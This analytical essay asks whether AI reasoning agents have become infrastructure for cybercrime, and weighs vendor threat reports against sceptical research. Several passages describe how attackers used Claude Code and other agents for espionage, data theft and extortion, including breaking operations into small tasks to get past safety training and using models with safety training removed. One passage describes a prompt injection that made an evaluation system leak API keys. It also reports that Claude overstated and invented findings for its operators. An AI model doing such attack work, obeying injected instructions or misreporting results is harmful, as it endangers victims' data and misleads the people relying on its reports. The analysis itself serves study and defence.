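# Whether general-purpose reasoning models make operational infrastructure a new category of risk

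## The claim and the terms it uses

Criminals, fraudsters and state intelligence services now use general-purpose AI models in their operations, often the same commercial products that office workers and programmers use. Some security companies and AI laboratories argue that this creates a new kind of threat. They say that one person can run operations that used to take a team, and that each operation leaves behind material that makes the next one easier. Other analysts agree that this use is happening but expect its effect to stay modest, because completing a crime takes much more than a capable model. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about the meaning of words, several of which are technical terms.

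### From model to agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform many kinds of task. The term covers a language model that drafts letters, writes code and summarises research papers, but not a program that only plays chess.

A general-purpose reasoning model is a general-purpose model that its developers have trained to work through problems in many steps. The text it produces on the way to an answer is called its "chain of thought". According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can easily check, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and reward it for correct answers. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers published their method, the reward depended only on the final answer. Long chains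 of reasoning emerged anyway, and they improved the results. A user can therefore get better answers by letting the model compute for longer. The method works best on tasks where success is easy to verify. These include parts of a computer intrusion, such as getting a program to run or finding a password that opens an account.

A model by itself only produces output, and it needs other software to act. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain how this works in coding tools in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of AI in the criminal underground. Developers train the model to write requests in a fixed format, such as a request to read a particular file. Ordinary software scans the output for these requests, carries them out and returns the results to the model, and the process repeats. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reduces this loop to three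 steps: gather context, take action, observe the outcome.

A model that works in such a loop, using each result to choose its next step, is called an agent. The surrounding code, tools, stored notes and instructions are its scaffold (some writers say "harness"). A scaffold can matter as much as the model. Stored notes, for example, let an agent resume work days later where it left off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites cases in which outsiders reportedly used scaffolding to get more cyber capability from a model than pre-release tests had measured.

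### Threat models and the attack lifecycle

A threat model, in the security sense used here, is a defender's account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, how they might do it and how likely they are to succeed. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) builds one for a personal AI agent. It starts from the assets and the damage their loss would cause, then uses attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes to that damage, to estimate how likely the damage is. Such estimates usually rest on assumptions about the attacker's skill, time and staff. A small firm might assume, for example, that no competent team would spend a week attacking it.

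The attack lifecycle is the sequence of stages in a cyber operation, from choosing and studying a target to taking data or causing damage. Security writers also call it the "kill chain", and they divide it in different ways. In an invented example, an operator (the person or group who directs a harmful operation) wants to steal customer records from Larkfield Parcels, a delivery firm with 400 staff.

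| Stage | What the operator does | Work it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying the target | Reads the firm's public pages and notes which of its systems face the internet | Searching, reading, keeping notes |
| Preparing | Assembles software, rents servers, drafts a message to staff | Programming, writing, setting up machines |
| Getting in | Persuades an employee to give up a password | Deception, or knowledge of a software flaw |
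| Moving through the network | Looks for a route from that one account to the customer database | Reading unfamiliar systems, trial and error |
| Taking the data | Copies the records out and sorts them for anything of value | Handling large, untidy files |
| Making money | Sells the records, or threatens to publish them | Bargaining, collecting payment, hiding the proceeds |

The operator could also get in through a flaw in the firm's software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Thieves often do not need one, because many firms are slow to install existing fixes.

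Some stages require more resources than others, and those stages set the pace. An operator who can write a thousand persuasive messages a day but can sort only one stolen database a week gains little from writing messages faster. Google DeepMind (2025) built its method for testing models around this point. It analysed more than 12,000 real attempts in 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks, grouped them into seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the "bottleneck stages" where AI could most change the resources required.

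### What the proponents say

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the claim most fully in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its section on cyber operations is headed "From assistant to orchestrator". An assistant answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, while an orchestrator divides a job into tasks, gives them to other agents and acts on the results. Anthropic writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It supports this with cases it selected as the most notable it had found, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like.

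Anthropic describes the attacks as familiar (stolen credentials, unpatched devices, phishing) but says AI has changed their economics by lowering the cost of an operation while leaving the potential payoff about the same. Suppose stealing the Larkfield records would bring in $1,500 on average, after allowing for failures, and take 40 hours that the operator values at $50 each. The theft would cost $2,000, so the firm would not be worth robbing. If agents cut the operator's time to six hours and cost $100 to run, the total falls to $400 and the same records become worth stealing. The paper *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) had already argued that language models turn adaptive intelligence into a commodity and so make previously unprofitable attacks profitable.

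Autonomy in Anthropic's account is limited, since people still choose the targets, decide how to make money and review the results. The account also distinguishes autonomy from severity, because a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

Google's threat analysts came to their version of the claim gradually. In February 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a recurring report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, described "productivity gains" among attackers who used AI. In May, Google wrote of the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. In September, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, the company had still not observed an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end. On 16 November, Google announced that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant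 threshold".

The threshold is more modest than the publicity around it suggests. Google's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", at which AI models carry out several stages of the attack lifecycle with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, The Hill). Google used the phrase "without human involvement" for the narrower task of studying software updates and building attacks on the flaws they fix. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, making much the same point as Anthropic, that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and at greater scale. Google also conceded that some AI-generated exploits failed and that autonomous tools often left traces defenders could recognise.

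The word "infrastructure" comes from the security vendor Cyble, whose *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) opens by stating that AI "has moved from an experimental capability into operational infrastructure". In the next paragraph, Cyble writes that attackers "are not reinventing their playbooks" but are compressing the slowest parts of them. It adds that it knows of no evidence, from any operation revealed through disruption, that AI gave attackers abilities they could not have obtained otherwise. Cyble does not define "operational infrastructure" in this passage. The phrase ordinarily means a standing resource that many operations share and depend on, rather than a tool used once.

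All three companies have something to sell. Cyble is a security company, and its summary ends by calling for "a fundamental rethink" of how security teams work. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) pairs the warning with a product, Google AI Threat Defense. Anthropic sells the models in question, so when it reports misuse it has caught, it also advertises its vigilance and, indirectly, the power of its products. Hughes and colleagues use the word "criti-hype" for alarm about AI that exaggerates the technology's importance and helps to attract investment. The companies' observations may still be accurate, and they hold records that nobody else has. But their commercial motives are a reason to give more weight to what they concede against their own interest, such as the absence of new techniques, than to their headlines.

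Laboratories could also overlook misuse because they see only what happens on their own services. They do not see what an operator does with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight.

Sceptics answer that criminals had already automated, outsourced and packaged much of this work before capable models existed, and that other obstacles keep actual harm from rising as fast as model capabilities. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and they see an intensification of existing criminal services "rather than a rupture".

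Hardly anyone in either camp rests the case on new attack techniques. In an October 2025 report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the actors it had banned were "building AI into their existing workflows", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that AI has so far mainly sped up or scaled up existing methods of attack. The camps disagree about how much the added speed and scale matter, and whether enough of both can create a different kind of threat.

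### The argument in steps

The proponents rarely set their case out formally. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. General-purpose reasoning models, run as agents, now do sustained operational work.
2. The need for people to do that work used to limit harmful operations.
3. So each operator can do more than before.
4. The gains build on themselves.
5. Friction between a capable model and a completed harm does not cancel the gains.

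Therefore, general-purpose reasoning models that serve as operational infrastructure are a new category of risk.

All five premises are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false, or to be true of one kind of harm and false of another. This matters because the claim covers much more than computer intrusion. Anthropic's report alone extends to influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

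Premise 1 concerns the difference between answering questions and completing a job that takes hours or days. Premise 2 is a claim about what limited cyber operations in the past. Anthropic names two constraints, the supply of working exploits and the supply of skilled people to use them. If the real limit was something else, such as the difficulty of turning stolen data into money, cheap labour would not remove it.

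Premise 3 needs evidence of its own, even though it seems to follow from the two before it. Its measure is leverage, the number of operations completed per hour of human work. If the Larkfield thief used to complete one theft in 40 hours and now completes five in the same time, leverage has risen fivefold. If she spends the hours she saved checking her agents' mistakes, it may not have risen at all. Leverage differs from uplift, which is how much more an operator achieves with AI than with the best alternative without it. That alternative might be a ready-made attack kit or a hired specialist, so uplift can be small even when the model does much of the work. Anthropic defines uplift more loosely, as how much more harm is done with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth.

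Premise 4 is about compounding, which is growth in which the products of earlier operations speed up later gains. A steady five thefts a month is high leverage without compounding. The thefts would compound if the passwords and code from each batch sped up the next, raising the monthly count from five to seven to ten. The premise is stronger than a claim that misuse is growing, since misuse also grows when more people take it up or when the models improve.

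Premise 5 concerns deployment friction, which is everything that slows or prevents completed harm once a capable model exists. Examples include safeguards in the model, banned accounts, failed exploits, alert defenders and trouble collecting the money. The premise can hold even if friction is large, as long as a substantial gain remains despite it.

The conceptual step is the inference from the five premises to the conclusion. Measurement can in principle establish the marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing means already allow, but not how large or what sort of addition makes a new category. Someone could accept all the premises and still describe the result as much more of an old problem, and anyone who disagreed would have to defend a standard for telling kinds of risk apart. The word "infrastructure" raises a similar difficulty earlier in the argument,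 because a model can do a great deal of work for an operator without the operation depending on it.

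## When a model is infrastructure and not just a tool

Cyble and Kasada (2026) have both called AI "operational infrastructure" for attackers. Kasada, which sells defences against automated abuse, used the term after sales of paid AI accounts jumped on the criminal marketplaces it monitors. Whether the term fits depends on what a resource must do to count as infrastructure, and on whether AI models do that for the people who misuse them.

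### Four tests

Operational infrastructure, in the ordinary sense of a standing resource that many operations share and depend on, has to pass four tests:

1. The resource stands ready between operations, so nobody has to rebuild it for each one.
2. Many different tasks share it.
3. Operations stop or slow sharply without it.
4. It has a supply market, where operators can buy, rent or trade it.

A supply market is more a sign that a model is infrastructure than part of the definition, since people rarely keep paying for something they can easily do without. Dependence is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing the model with the operator's next-best option. A thief who needs six hours for a task with a model and 40 without one depends heavily on having a model. If a rival model would let her finish in seven hours, she depends very little on which of the two she uses.

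A tool, in the narrow sense, is something an operator uses for a particular job, such as a program that guesses passwords. A weapon is the part of an attack that does the damage, such as software that locks a victim's files. Infrastructure supports many such jobs and attacks, so its loss affects all of them. An operator who hires a service pays a specialist for a result and leaves the method to the specialist, who can quit, cheat or talk to the police. An operator who rents a model still has to direct it and check its work. The categories overlap, since a hired service can become infrastructure once many operators rely on it.

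A model is operational infrastructure for crime if offenders rely on it, even if society could lose it without much trouble. "Critical infrastructure" is a separate term for power grids, water supplies and other systems whose failure would endanger the public.

Security analysts also use "infrastructure" more narrowly, to mean the servers, internet addresses and domain names behind an attack. In its May 2026 report, Google classified its observations using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques involving AI. It put relay servers that pass requests to AI services under "Acquire Infrastructure", but generative AI under "Obtain Capabilities". By that convention, a model is a capability that an attacker obtains, much like software. Anyone who uses "infrastructure" more broadly, as Cyble and Kasada do, has to show that attackers depend on a model as well as use it.

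### Older cases and new ones

| Case | Ready between operations | Shared by many tasks | Operations suffer without it | Supply market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Yes | Yes | Only if all of them disappeared | No, since anyone can search for free | Fails |
| Rented network of hijacked computers | Yes | Yes | Yes, where an attack needs many machines | Yes | Passes |
| Cybercrime sold as a service | Often | Yes | Yes, for buyers who lack the skill | Yes | Mostly passes |
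| Single script written by a chatbot | No | No | No, another script would do | No | Fails |
| Fleet of agents on a schedule | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, unless people take over the work | Only for the model underneath | Passes in part |

Whether a search engine counts as infrastructure depends on whether one imagines losing a single supplier or all of them. An operator who studies targets uses a search engine constantly, but losing it would not hinder her because she could switch to another. If every search engine vanished at once, her work would become much slower. The same ambiguity arises with models.

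A botnet, or network of hijacked computers, meets every criterion. Its owner keeps it running and rents it to one customer to flood a website with traffic and to another to send spam. Neither customer could assemble thousands of machines in a reasonable time.

Cybercrime sold as a service passes the tests when it is a standing service, but not when it is a one-off job. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines a standing service that supplies crypters, programs that disguise malicious software to evade antivirus products. It reviews earlier research, including an eleven-year study of the site Hack Forums in which Akyazi found that supply and demand for criminal services stayed stable even after takedowns of major marketplaces. Buyers seem to have depended on the trade as a whole more than on any one marketplace.

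A script that a chatbot writes for one job is not infrastructure, although the chatbot itself may be. A scheduled fleet of agents, such as the thirteen collection agents that Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking espionage group running, is ready even when its owners are away. But the fleet is private to one group, and only the underlying model is for sale. A ban on the group's accounts would stop the fleet until its owners found another model.

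Researchers were already using the word "infrastructure" for the resources cybercriminals share before the current debate about models. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of a global takedown of services that knock websites offline for a fee, cites a 2020 paper by Collier, Clayton, Hutchings and Thomas titled *Cybercrime Is (Often) Boring: Maintaining the Infrastructure of Cybercrime Economies*. Since criminals already had shared infrastructure, showing that models are now part of it would not establish a new kind of risk. Any difference would have to be in what models supply. A botnet supplies machines and internet addresses, whereas a model supplies work that adapts to the problem, which operators used to do themselves or hire people to do.

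### The trade in model access

The best evidence that operators depend on models comes from the market in stolen and unauthorised access. Most leading commercial models run on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. People use them through an app, and programs use them through an API (application programming interface), with a key that identifies the account to bill. A session token similarly identifies a user who has already logged in. Anyone with a valid key or token can use the account.

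Thieves collect API keys from infected computers and from places where companies have accidentally published them, such as public code. According to Anthropic, they often sell the keys to brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers, and the resellers use each key until its allowance runs out, then switch to the next. Okta, a login security company, examined one batch of stolen data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that the batch held thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys. CyberInsider reports that Google found a server whose dashboard could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services.

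Other resellers sign up for free trials and promotional credit under fake identities instead of stealing accounts. They sell this access, sometimes at 70 to 90 per cent below the standard subscription price. A configuration error at one such service, Poison Claude, revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

Demand and prices appear to have risen fast. On the marketplaces Kasada watches, sales of paid AI accounts went from an average of six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed roughly flat. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, writes that Google's September report found that average underground prices for AI accounts had more than doubled during the year. These included accounts for Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin.

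These figures support the supply test better than they support dependence. The increase Kasada reports starts from almost nothing, and a count of sales does not show what the buyers did next. Criminal demand is only one possible reason for the higher prices. Okta notes that AI companies have been raising their official prices, which would make stolen accounts more valuable to any buyer. Kasada also found that experienced developers in the criminal communities it monitors remained wary of AI, and that some fraud operators still used spreadsheets, which suggests that those operators are unlikely to depend on a model.

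Many customers are not attackers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Most of the researchers who wrote those papers worked in places such as China, where access to some leading models is restricted. Other users get unofficial access for free. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free access in AI products into independent APIs, 93 per cent of them created in 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms were available to examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. A programmer who uses such a project to save money breaks a provider's rules, but that is not evidence about whether attackers need AI to break into computer networks.

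Resold model access is also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues checked the identity of 24 model connections sold by three of the resellers by comparing their answers with those characteristic of each advertised model, and 11 failed. On a medical test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions correctly through the official service, but what the resellers sold as the same model answered about 37 per cent correctly. Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Rapid7, another security company, likewise describes the market for criminal AI as volatile and prone to hype, with some services that are little more than public models repackaged at inflated prices.

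GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic tracked, profited from this confusion. It advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. The scheme depended on a steady supply of people who wanted discounted access, so it is good evidence of demand. It also shows that the market can be unreliable for an operation that needs a capable model every day, since an attacker who buys from such a reseller may get a weaker model and have his own credentials stolen.

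### Loot, computing power and cover

A stolen key is worth more to an attacker than the price of a subscription. Anthropic lists three benefits: loot, compute and cover.

A thief can sell the key itself. The criminal group UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Anthropic says access to AI is now the only goal of several groups.

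The key gives an attacker computing power to run long jobs at the owner's expense. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may call the model thousands of times during a task. Okta reports that stolen access cost one organisation nearly $1 million and an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits. A software architect received an unexpected bill for $25,000.

A stolen key gives an attacker cover because the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's legitimate owner. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with the owners'. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, used one stolen key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations.

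GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, combined these motives. He had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, in one case taking about 26 gigabytes of data and seeking between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He then turned to the AI industry, planting malicious instructions in the system an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. These made the system reveal its credentials, including working keys for several AI providers. His operation switched to the stolen keys automatically and kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. In a follow-on campaign, he attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful approach with small changes for each target.

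He said he wanted access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. The keys he obtained came from Anthropic's customers, and the company says he never got into its own systems. The case shows that an experienced thief valued a better model enough to put considerable effort into trying to get one. It also shows a limit of the trade, since criminals can resell only access that somebody already has.

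None of this quite proves that attackers depend on AI, since free computing and a false identity would also attract an attacker who could manage well without it. Cases in which the model does the operation's main work are better evidence. The hacktivist's campaign is one. Xanthorox, a product sold by criminals, is another, because its sellers would have had little to offer without public models. It was advertised on the dark web as custom-built offensive AI, but ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that it ran on open-source tools and public models such as Gemini.

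The best evidence would be what happens when operators lose access to the model. Studies of takedowns provide such evidence for older criminal services, but the published misuse cases do not. For example, Anthropic reports that it banned the accounts of the espionage group with the thirteen agents, but it doesn't say whether the group's work stopped, slowed or moved to another model.

### The provider as a chokepoint

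The provider of a hosted model can watch an operator who depends on it and can cut her off. Anthropic and Google have reasons to expel criminal customers, and both do so, whereas the owner of a botnet has every reason to protect his. Some providers also detect stolen sessions, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. Few suppliers of earlier criminal infrastructure were large, legitimate companies that could see this much of how customers used their products.

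Operators have prepared for bans. Google observed two China-linked groups, UNC6201 trying to use a publicly available program that registers premium AI accounts in bulk, and UNC5673 pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. Losing one pooled account does little to disrupt the operation, and the relay makes it harder for any provider to see the whole operation. Relay operators also leave traces, and Google recommends that providers look for these in network data.

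Spreading work across several companies' models further weakens each company's control. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server where Google's analysts found a system that turned newly published software fixes into attacks. The system was connected to several models, including frontier models and models running locally, so no single provider could have shut it down.

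Attackers can run an open-weight model without a provider. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google saw open-weight models running inside hacked cloud systems and suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group. The requests never passed through a commercial AI service. Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that detection therefore depended more on the victim's own security controls.

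Altered models are also plentiful. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models, mostly open models that people had modified to stop refusing harmful requests. Users had downloaded 25 of them more than a million times each. Downloads are a poor measure of crime, however. The study found only 32 listings related to such models on the three underground forums it examined, and many of those were for erotic role-play.

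Running a capable model still takes powerful hardware. Attackers can buy, rent or steal it, but each option gives someone a chance to notice them. In April 2026 an intruder used a leaked access token to set up expensive graphics processors at a victim's cost, creating a bill that a finance department may notice. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes decoy servers that looked like carelessly exposed, privately run AI systems. Intruders used the models they found there, and some downloaded altered models to the decoys for later misuse. The ability to stop misuse has partly moved from the company that makes the model to the owners of the computers, who are more numerous and mostly less watchful.

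How much a ban achieves depends on the user's next-best option. In the invented theft from Larkfield Parcels, agents cut the thief's costs from $2,000 to $400, and she takes $1,500 on average. If the provider bans her and she finds another key within an hour, she loses $50 worth of time plus the price of the key. If she has to use a less capable open-weight model, the job might take $750 worth of her time (15 hours) and $150 of computing, which still leaves a profit. With no model at all, her costs would return to $2,000 and she would give up. Her business therefore depends on having some AI model, but it could survive the loss of any one provider, or even of all hosted models.

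This creates a difficulty for the proponents. If operators depend heavily on hosted models, a handful of companies can disrupt them, and the danger is smaller than the word "infrastructure" suggests. If operators can replace a banned account within the hour, bans achieve little, but no particular model is indispensable. The proponents can reply that operators depend on the whole class of models, as customers of criminal services depended on the market more than on any one marketplace. That reply is reasonable and becomes stronger as open-weight models become good enough for the work.

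The trade in access suggests that many operators find downloadable models not yet good enough or too troublesome to run. People who could download a model for free are paying for hosted ones or stealing access to them, and GTG-50020 tried to obtain one that was not on sale. Free computing and cover explain part of this preference. The evidence is also skewed toward hosted models, because providers rarely see privately run ones. For now, hosted models clearly meet the tests of readiness, sharing and supply. They meet the test of dependence for some operators, including the hacktivist and the sellers of Xanthorox, but clearly not for the fraudsters with spreadsheets.

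## AI as labour for harmful operations

An operator would have good reason to depend on a model that did most of her work. Proponents claim in Premise 1 of their argument that this already happens, with general-purpose reasoning models run as agents doing sustained operational work.

Labour here means carrying out tasks rather than supplying information about how to do them. A model supplies information if it tells the thief who is after Larkfield's customer records where firms usually keep such records, and she then looks for them herself. An agent that logs in with the stolen password, searches the network and brings back the records supplies labour. If the model writes a program that she runs to steal the records, the case falls in between, because the model has done only part of the work.

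An agent does "sustained" work if it can carry on for hours through unexpected problems without a person steering it. Ordinary software can guess passwords for a week, but it stops being useful when it meets a login page its author did not foresee.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company tracks as GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing its extent and banning accounts. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

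The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the scaffold split the operation into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. The instances surveyed the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems, and sorted data by its value as intelligence. Claude also kept written records so that a campaign could resume after a break. The group seems to have handed its access to other teams afterwards. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs.

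People chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate despite training meant to prevent this. They also approved each move from studying a system to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. In one sequence it describes, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

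Anthropic bases the 80 to 90 per cent figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests (several per second at the peak) and patterns of activity, but gives no formula, so the figure is less exact than it looks. This kind of evidence is a better measure of how busy an agent was than of how much it contributed. If an agent ran 900 fruitless checks while its operator made 100 decisions, the agent would account for 90 per cent of the actions, but the operator's decisions might still explain any success the operation had.

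Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to spend time checking every claimed result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Without an error rate, outsiders cannot tell how many hours of checking accompanied the few minutes of approval in Anthropic's examples.

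Outsiders have little else to check the account against. The disclosure names no victims, does not explain why Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state, and omits the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes such traces for several groups. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation of a different attacker by the security company Acronis, criticises this kind of reporting in general, calling the failure rate of AI agents "severely underreported". The criticism fits the GTG-1002 disclosure, which acknowledges failures but does not say how many there were.

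### The ShinyHunters affiliates

By 2026 ordinary criminals were working in a similar way. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks together as GTG-50014, seem to have used separate tools for the same kind of data theft and extortion.

One affiliate specialised in suppliers, whose systems hold the data of many other firms. It broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's business customers. It then copied a store of login sessions that held more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for Microsoft cloud accounts at more than 40 organisations. This took about 34 hours, and Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

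The numbers are large partly because the thieves reached one place where a supplier kept credentials for 40 organisations, so they did not have to break into each one in those 34 hours. Once an intruder has that access, copying 2,000 tokens takes little more effort than copying 20. Anthropic does not report how many of the tokens still worked or whether anyone used them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the figures without independently confirming them.

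Other break-ins by the same affiliates are better evidence of what the agents contributed. One went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators typically set a goal, such as using a particular password or retrieving a kind of data, and left the agent to examine the system, write and run programs, and keep trying until it succeeded. Anthropic adds that very often the operator may not have understood the systems involved. An operator who did not understand them could not have dictated every step, so the agent must have worked out at least some of the steps itself.

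In this case, a French-speaking affiliate known as frkoo used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. An existing scanning program, not a reasoning model, did this part of the automated work. In another theft, which reached the data of thousands of organisations through one supplier, Claude helped the attacker understand the supplier's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, which is closer to the work of a skilled assistant.

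The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held the records of tens of millions of passengers. They also claimed they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, though Anthropic reports this only as a claim. People still handled the extortion, in one case posting stolen data on a public website to press the victim to pay. They also made mistakes. For example, frkoo left the address of one of his servers exposed. Anthropic does not mention any ransom payment or say how many break-ins failed.

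### One operator and twelve agents

The Acronis investigation is more informative about failure because its evidence came from the attacker's server. The server held more than 90,000 files, including his command history and his agents' conversations. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the researchers are highly confident the attacker is one person, based in Hualien, Taiwan.

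*Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a man who set up twelve agents to manage his servers, scan for weaknesses, break into targets and write reports. Some of the agents were idle. He called the system BOSSAI and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries. The agents broke into or took data from about ten, all in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the attacks succeeded against no more than about one target in twenty.

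The agents copied emergency dispatch records for seven districts of Taipei, including times and street-level locations. They got into at least 18 database tables at a company that supplies dispatch technology, because nobody had changed the original password. They also found a fire department platform where any visitor could see patient data from 2018, including heart readings and video from ambulances. Acronis says in its summary that the attacker stole medical data, but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account of this platform shows only that the records were exposed. In Thailand, the agents picked out 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and collected data from three universities.

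The operation had many other failures. The agents had no confirmed success against four other emergency-service targets, and the critical flaw that a scanning tool reported at Taiwan's disaster-response centre did not exist. The operator had told his agents not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base, a potentially valuable target, because they classed it as out of scope. The agents could not message each other, so he copied and pasted output from one to another.

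His choice of models explains part of this. Commercial models helped him build his servers, but they and Chinese open-source models mostly refused to help with the attacks. He therefore ran the attacking agents almost entirely on his own machines, using models altered to remove their safety training. Acronis found that these models were less effective and short of computing power. They made frequent mistakes and sometimes produced more material than one man could handle.

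The case supports premise 1, since software did most of the attacking, but "twelve agents" overstates the help he had. He did a good deal of the work himself, carrying messages between the agents, checking their false reports and discovering too late what they had skipped. It is uncertain how much of this someone with stronger models would have to do. The ShinyHunters affiliates, who used Claude, seem to have had less trouble, but nobody has published their agents' conversations.

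### A workforce assembled in six hours

GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group that built a custom scaffold. An attacker needed far less preparation in a case that Google's investigators traced to the second quarter of 2026. The attacker, who Google suspects was after money, combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions. The resulting agents scanned other organisations' systems for weaknesses and harvested thousands of credentials. According to CyberInsider, they also fixed errors and changed internet addresses without waiting for a person.

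News accounts differ slightly on what took less than six hours. CyberInsider says the attackers built and launched the operation in that time, while Google, quoted by eSecurity Planet, says they "completed" the harvesting campaign. Either would be quick, but the attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems and ran the agents from there, SiliconANGLE reports. This gave the agents computing power, and traffic that looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

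Google considered the campaign significant for its speed and independence, since the techniques were already familiar. The campaign matters for premise 1 because it took so little to set up. If someone with a chatbot and some text files can do in an afternoon what previously took a team and a custom scaffold, many more people can use agent labour. One case cannot establish how reliably this works. Google also watched a China-linked espionage group try to design an agent that would study targets and decide what to do next, but the group never progressed beyond trying to build it. Harvested credentials also don't guarantee access, and the published accounts do not include how many of the thousands worked or what the attacker earned from them.

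### What changed in a year

Two cases from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, show where things stood earlier.

The first is an extortion operation by one criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins and disguised malicious software. It also sorted the stolen records, suggested ransom amounts based on the victims' finances and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal supplied his preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

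In the other case, North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, and sent their salaries to their government, which is under international sanctions. Writing software, mostly the visible parts of websites and apps, made up 90 per cent of their activity on Claude, and preparing for interviews made up the other 10 per cent. The operatives apparently could not write basic code or a professional email without help. The regime had previously trained such workers for years at its leading universities.

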